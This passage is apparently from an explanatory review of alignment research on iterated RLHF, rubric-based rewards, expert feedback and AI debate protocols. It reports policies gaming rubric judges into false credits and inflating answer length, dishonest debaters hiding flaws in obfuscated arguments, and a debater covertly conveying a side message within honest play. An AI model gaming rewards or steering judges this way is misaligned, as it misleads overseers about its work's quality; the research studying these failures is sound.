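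A stable point may have a high average loss. In the example with a factor of 0.5, suppose readers also disagree more about extreme outputs, so that their targets have a standard deviation equal to the output. Retraining still leads to an output of 2, because the mean target there is 2, and the average loss is also 2. An output of 0.4 would reduce the average loss to 0.4. Retraining doesn't find it, because each round treats the readers' current spread as fixed.

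Even a stable point with zero loss may not be what people originally wanted. In the first example, readers start with a target of 1 and end with a target of 2. The final loss is zero because their target has changed to match the model, and the mathematics does not show whether this change is an improvement.

The condition is little help for large neural networks, because their losses don't have positive curvature everywhere. We need experiments to tell whether repeated retraining works for them.

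### Repeated rounds of RLHF

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model supplied the judgements. It had 7 billion parameters and compared answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. The researchers repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

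They varied three choices:

- **Data.** Each new reward model learned from the latest preferences only, from all preferences so far, or from a sample of constant size.
- **Reward.** The policy optimised the latest reward model, an average of all of them, or the lowest score that any of them gave.
- **Starting point.** Each round began from the original fine-tuned model, from the previous round's policy, or from a mixture of the two.

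With one round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive however the data were combined, even when the reward model was trained only on the latest preferences. Fresh judgements therefore helped without increasing the amount of training data, though keeping all the data worked better still. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every setup.

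Training was most reliable when each round began from the original model. When training continued from the previous policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming too uniform. Mixing the two starting points led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

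This is evidence against part of the low-stakes argument, which relies on a system recovering from its mistakes after training on new data. In these runs, new data repaired the reward model but not always the policy. The models were small, and restarting from an earlier version avoided the problem, so the training method may be the cause. The experiment also doesn't cover influence on the judge, because the policy changed which answers the gold model evaluated but not how it evaluated each one.

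### Repeated feedback from an expert

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, May 2026) considers the case where an expert can judge the work well but has time for only a small part of it. A weaker model grades most of the answers. In one version of the method, training stops when the expert's scores begin to fall, the expert writes comments on fresh answers, and these comments improve the grader before training resumes.

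Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in alignment research. Each model also served as its own grader, and a stronger Claude model acted as the expert. The performance gap is the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, and a method's success is the share of that gap it recovers. Training directly took on the order of 100,000 expert scores and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans.

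| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader without the expert's comments | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with rubrics based on the comments | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on the comments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

With more feedback, the fine-tuned grader also closed the whole gap for stories, using a third as many expert judgements as direct training. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores for stories led to overoptimisation within 200 steps of every update, although each update briefly brought the grader back into agreement with the expert. A grader trained on the expert's written comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both.

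Ye and Benton also tested whether agreement between grader and expert predicts progress. They measured the correlation between the two sets of scores after subtracting each prompt's average. To a first approximation, a small training step raises the expert's score if this correlation is positive. In practice, the expert's score sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. Measuring the correlation with little noise also took about 1,000 expert judgements. After a period of optimisation, rubrics and examples based on new comments generally couldn't restore the initial level of agreement.

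The researchers ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. The expert was a language model whose scores were also the final measure, so the results show how efficiently training can raise those scores, but not whether the model's judgement is sound. Even training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the outputs much the same, and the researchers had to choose by hand when to stop training.

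## What can be guaranteed for open-ended tasks that are hard to judge?

A research plan has no reference answer, and nobody can tell at a glance whether it is sound. Developers can make the judgement easier by breaking it into parts. They can list the criteria for a good plan in a rubric and have a model check each one, or have two models debate the plan until the judge only has to settle one small disputed step. Training on a rubric can converge, but only towards a high score on that rubric. Theorems about debate show that an honest debater can win with few human judgements, but they describe optimal play, which gradient training may never reach.

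### How a rubric becomes a reward

In the form that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use, a judge model reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. Ignoring the minus signs when adding up, the score is

R = (weights of desirable features present + weights of undesirable features absent) / (sum of all weights)

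Suppose the rubric for a research plan gives 5 points for a testable hypothesis, 3 for controlling for other causes, 1 for a budget and −3 for unsupported claims. A plan with a hypothesis, a budget and one unsupported claim scores (5 + 1)/12, or 0.50. Removing the unsupported claim raises the score to 0.75. Keeping the claim and adding a sentence that merely mentions other causes also raises it to 0.75, if the judge accepts that sentence as controlling for them. A fatal flaw does not affect the score if no criterion covers it.

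Training then usually uses GRPO. If the rubrics and the judge stay fixed, the policy-gradient guarantee applies as it does to any other reward. This ensures convergence to a stationary point of the rubric score that this particular judge gives, but not that the plans become sound.

### When many criteria make a reliable verdict

Using more criteria can average out a judge's mistakes, but only under certain conditions. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider a judge that compares two answers by adding up weighted verdicts on separate criteria. They assume that each criterion favours the better answer more often than not, and that the criteria's errors are not too strongly correlated.

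For m equally weighted criteria, their bound becomes

chance of a wrong verdict ≤ exp( −½ · mμ² / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

Here μ is the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones, ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria, and the variance of each verdict is at most 1. If each criterion is right 70% of the time, μ is 0.4. With independent errors, the bound is 20% for 20 criteria and 0.03% for 100. With a correlation of just 0.1, the bound never falls below 45%, however many criteria the rubric has. The true error rate may be lower, but ten criteria that all favour long answers don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

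A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers, GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric. Accuracy fell to 42.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from the prompts alone, and rose to 66.8% when the rubric writer could also see sample answers. Shen and colleagues' method reached 73.3%. It splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes overlapping ones, and gives less weight to those that tend to agree with each other. It also discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, which assumes that the stronger model usually gives the better answer.

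### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two reasons why a rising rubric score may not mean better answers. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, which they call verifier failure. Or the judge may apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. To detect verifier failure, they gave the same answers and rubrics to a reference panel of three leading models from different companies. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of the criteria in each field.

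Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members judged unmet. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones.

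Even a judge that makes random mistakes will produce some false new credits, so the increase in their share is more informative than its level. Part of the increase could come from real improvement slowing down, which leaves fewer genuine new credits. But the scores also diverged in the medical run with the weak judge. The judge's score kept rising, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36.

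HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The 53,447 false credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or gave credit for a related point instead of the required one. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

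A developer without a reference panel may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without the rubric. The average difference in log-probability per token approximates a KL divergence, and it shrinks as the model learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. Closeness, which rises as this difference shrinks, had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score in each of the four main runs, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Each setting was run only once, so these results don't guarantee that the signal works elsewhere.

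### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for gaps in the rubric, the researchers had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel judged the answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. On medical questions, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it.

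| Rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics put too little weight on avoiding errors. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. The researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would solve the problem, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

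The size of the split also depends on the judges' instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges without the rubric to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. They had checked the panel against human experts on single criteria, where it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but they had not checked its overall ratings this way. The results show that two reasonable ways of judging the same answers can disagree sharply after training, but they don't show which answers patients or doctors would choose.

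### Different judges, different models

Even with the same rubric, the choice of judge affects what a model learns. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five different judges, each of which read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The difference between the highest and lowest of the trained models' scores was about as large as the lowest-scoring model's gain from training.

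Training on the average of two judges' ratings led to a score of 0.307, which was worse than training on the better judge alone (0.338) but better than training on the other (0.296). Liu and colleagues then took the roughly 5% of answers on which these two judges disagreed most and replaced each one's reward with the average for its prompt, so GRPO neither encouraged nor discouraged those answers. This raised the score to 0.347. Their best method, which also gives more weight to the judge whose rating is more certain, reached 0.364 with a different pair of judges.

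This suggests that disagreement between judges can identify unreliable rewards, but it cannot identify errors that both judges make. The measured gain may also partly reflect a shared bias, because GPT-4o-mini was one of the training judges and also graded the HealthBench answers. On a science benchmark with known answers, the advantage over the best single judge was much smaller (41.2% against 40.6%).

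Several judges also encouraged very long answers. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of answers in one test reached the length limit. With another judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from about 3,900 to 1,800 characters and slightly raised the score. The penalty works like an extra criterion that the developers added after noticing a gap in the rubric.

### Checking one disputed line

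Debate uses a second model to look for what the judge would otherwise miss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 for training models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

Suppose model A writes out a calculation with a million lines, and model B looks for a mistake. B points to line 618,204, where A wrote 47 + 38 = 75. The judge checks this one sum and rules against A. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one line doesn't follow from the lines it uses, and B can find such a line by repeating the calculation. If every line is right, B has no mistake to point to. The judge has to check only one line, however long the calculation is.

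Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, extend this idea to calculations that include human judgements. Let T be the number of steps, some of which ask a person a yes-or-no question of length l. If the person would always answer the same question the same way, there is a debate with these costs:

- **Honest debater:** time of order T log T
- **Judge:** time of order l log T
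- **Human judgements:** a fixed number, however large T is

The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing time. The debate is doubly efficient because the honest debater runs in polynomial time, provided T is polynomial in the length of the problem, and the judge needs far less time. The original theory of debate allowed both sides unlimited computation, so an honest model might have needed an impractical amount of time to win. The new protocol also allows cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers.

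### When people's answers vary

People may answer the same question differently, so the main theorem gives each question a probability of "yes". Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One question in the review is whether a study has a clear flaw. A estimates that 75% of people would say it does, and B can challenge this estimate. If B does, human raters answer the question, and A wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 75%.

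Small errors could add up over many steps, so the theorem also requires the calculation to be robust. Write M for the calculation, and O and O′ for two sets of probabilities that people answer "yes". M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input and every possible O′,

|P(M says yes under O) − P(M says yes under O′)| < K · (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

Under this condition, the honest debater needs time of order K²T log T, the judge needs time of order K² + l log T, and the number of human judgements is of order K². The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 if A is honest, and a false claim with probability at most 2/5 if B is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

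The condition excludes many long chains of reasoning. Suppose a conclusion holds only if people accept all of 1,000 steps. If they accept each step with probability 99.99%, all 1,000 pass about 90% of the time. If the probability is 99.9% per step, all 1,000 pass about 37% of the time. Changing each probability by 0.0009 therefore changes the result by more than 0.5, so K must be at least about 600. Since the number of judgements grows with K², the theorem saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

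A fixed number of judgements can be large. With K = 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The proof was not designed to give a practical number, so a better analysis might lower it. However, the theorem alone does not show that debate is feasible in practice.

For a request such as "write a sound research plan", model A proposes a plan and an argument for it, and the debate checks the argument. The theorem applies only if people could verify the whole argument by reading it carefully, given enough time, and if the model predicts human judgements accurately. It does not help when nobody could tell, even after long study, whether a plan is sound.

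### How much must the judge read?

The count of human judgements leaves out the work of finding the disputed step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count every bit of the problem and the debate that the judge has to read.

If a circuit of s simple logic gates can compute the answer, the judge of a debate needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value is wrong. The judge then reads the gate's number and the stated values of the gate and its two inputs. For a million gates, this takes about 23 bits. The judge can't read much less than this, because when the answer depends on all n bits of the problem, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits.

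The paper proves more generally that any problem debate can decide efficiently needs only on the order of log n bits. This works because the debaters carry out the judge's work and argue about one step of it. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows fixed rules without error. It also concerns questions with exact answers, so a bit does not represent a judgement such as whether a study's method is sound.

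### A flaw that nobody can find

Writing out every step can be impractical, so in recursive debate, model A only splits a claim into smaller claims. Model B picks one to challenge, A splits that one, and they repeat this until the judge can settle the remaining claim. However, a dishonest A can hide a flaw where neither model can find it.

Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and A claims that x is prime. B can run a fast test and learn that the claim is false. A then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. At least one of these claims must be false, but B can't tell which without finding a factor, and no known method does this in a reasonable time, so B will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

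This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that such arguments also arose unplanned in earlier experiments. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making A write out the full argument, which B can check line by line.

### Assigning probabilities instead of finding the flaw

The same paper proposes prover-estimator debate. A, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and B, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. A must then choose a subclaim and say whether B's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim and ends with one human judgement.

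Suppose A makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither model knows which. B gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim A chooses is probably true, so B's estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If A hides the flaw in the same way again, the error falls to about 0.01. A's reward is proportional to the error, so hiding the flaw earns A very little.

This method makes some correct arguments harder to defend, because B can assign slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. The theorem therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. If 600 of 900 studies support a drug, 150 of the 600 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 600/150 = 4. If a conclusion depends on all q subclaims being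 correct, ρ is q. The paper's 2025 version defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that the 2026 version corrects.

Let d be the number of levels at which A can split a claim. The corrected theorem has two parts:

- **An honest prover can win.** If A can answer every subclaim and the argument is ρ-stable, A can earn an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever B does.
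- **A dishonest prover can be held back.** For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The estimator's computation is of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where each step may consult the prover's strategy.

The limit on a dishonest prover holds even for unstable arguments, so the protocol doesn't reward an incorrect argument, though it may reject a correct one.

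With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover can get a payoff of at least 1/256 (about 0.0039). Keeping the payoff of a prover that is right 80% of the time below this requires η to be less than 0.0008, which makes the factor 1/η² alone more than 1.6 million. Raising the number of subclaims per level from 5 to 10 multiplies the estimator's computation by another 65,000. If A keeps splitting a calculation of T steps in half, with both halves needed each time, the guaranteed payoff is only 1/(2T). Prover-estimator debate therefore suits conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence better than long chains in which every step matters.

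### Does the human define the right answer?

Both of these debate theorems define what is correct by human judgement. In the caffeine example, if 75% of raters say a study is flawed, 75% is the right estimate, even if the study is sound. The theorems allow for random variation in people's answers, but a consistent mistake, like that of the human who couldn't see a hidden failure, counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether doubly-efficient debate could still work if people answered some questions wrongly.

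*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats the truth as separate from what the person says. The person checks one model's claim piece by piece and may make mistakes. They accept the claim after enough successful checks and reject it if a check fails or time runs out. The theory requires limits on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly.

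Requiring more checks keeps out more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, with human error included. Requiring it to pass seven checks then limits the chance of accepting it to 0.8%, whatever the model outputs. But if a true claim passes each check 95% of the time, it passes all seven only 70% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check misses the problem 99% of the time. Even a person who makes no mistakes would need 459 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting this schedule to 1%, whereas checking every requirement once takes 100. An opponent who could point to the conflict would reduce the work to a single check, which is the main attraction of debate.

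A schedule has a list of requirements to sample from, which a research plan lacks. For a research plan, a developer would have to show how often each question exposes an unsound plan and how often people misjudge the reply, and the theory does not supply these rates. Zhang and colleagues used language models in place of the human in their simulations, so the results do not show how reliable people are.

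### What an honest debate can still convey

A debater usually has several honest ways to reach a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that this freedom lets a debater pursue a second aim. For example, a model arguing that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

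A theorem about doubly-efficient debate shows that deviations too small to affect the verdict can still reveal information about an unrelated question, and that this information can build up over a long debate. A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a consistent bias across many steps as well as a large error in one. This limits the behaviour studied but gives the judge more work. The theorem measures how much information the debate contains, and does not show that a human judge would notice it or change their mind.

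### Optimal play is not the same as training

All these debate theorems are about what a good strategy can achieve. In practice, developers would train the debaters by self-play, rewarding each model when it wins. The work on doubly-efficient debate describes this kind of training but doesn't prove that it converges to the honest strategy.

The prover-estimator paper also gives a guarantee for Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy chosen with the other's best reply in mind, and the other then gives that reply. In every approximate equilibrium where the prover moves first, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. This holds if the arguments are stable and the prover can answer every subclaim, both with high enough probability. The tolerance ε is chosen in advance, and a smaller ε makes the other conditions stricter.

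No general theorem guarantees that gradient training of large neural networks converges to Stackelberg equilibria, although the paper concludes that developers can train debaters with standard methods that do. Simple updates can cycle instead of converging even in a game with three possible answers, and the methods known to avoid this require demanding conditions. The paper's proof uses online gradient descent only to construct the estimator's probabilities, where the losses are convex. It does not cover training two networks whose weights keep changing in response to each other.

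Zhang and colleagues cite some encouraging experiments in which judges decided more accurately after hearing two language models debate than after questioning a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. These experiments measured the judges' accuracy, which can improve even if training never reaches an equilibrium.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say developers can use the prover's average payoff to tell whether prover-estimator training has succeeded, because a good estimator keeps a dishonest prover's payoff below a known threshold. But the theorem shows only that such an estimator exists. If training has produced a weaker one, a prover that gives wrong answers can also earn a high payoff, so developers would need separate evidence that the estimator is playing well.
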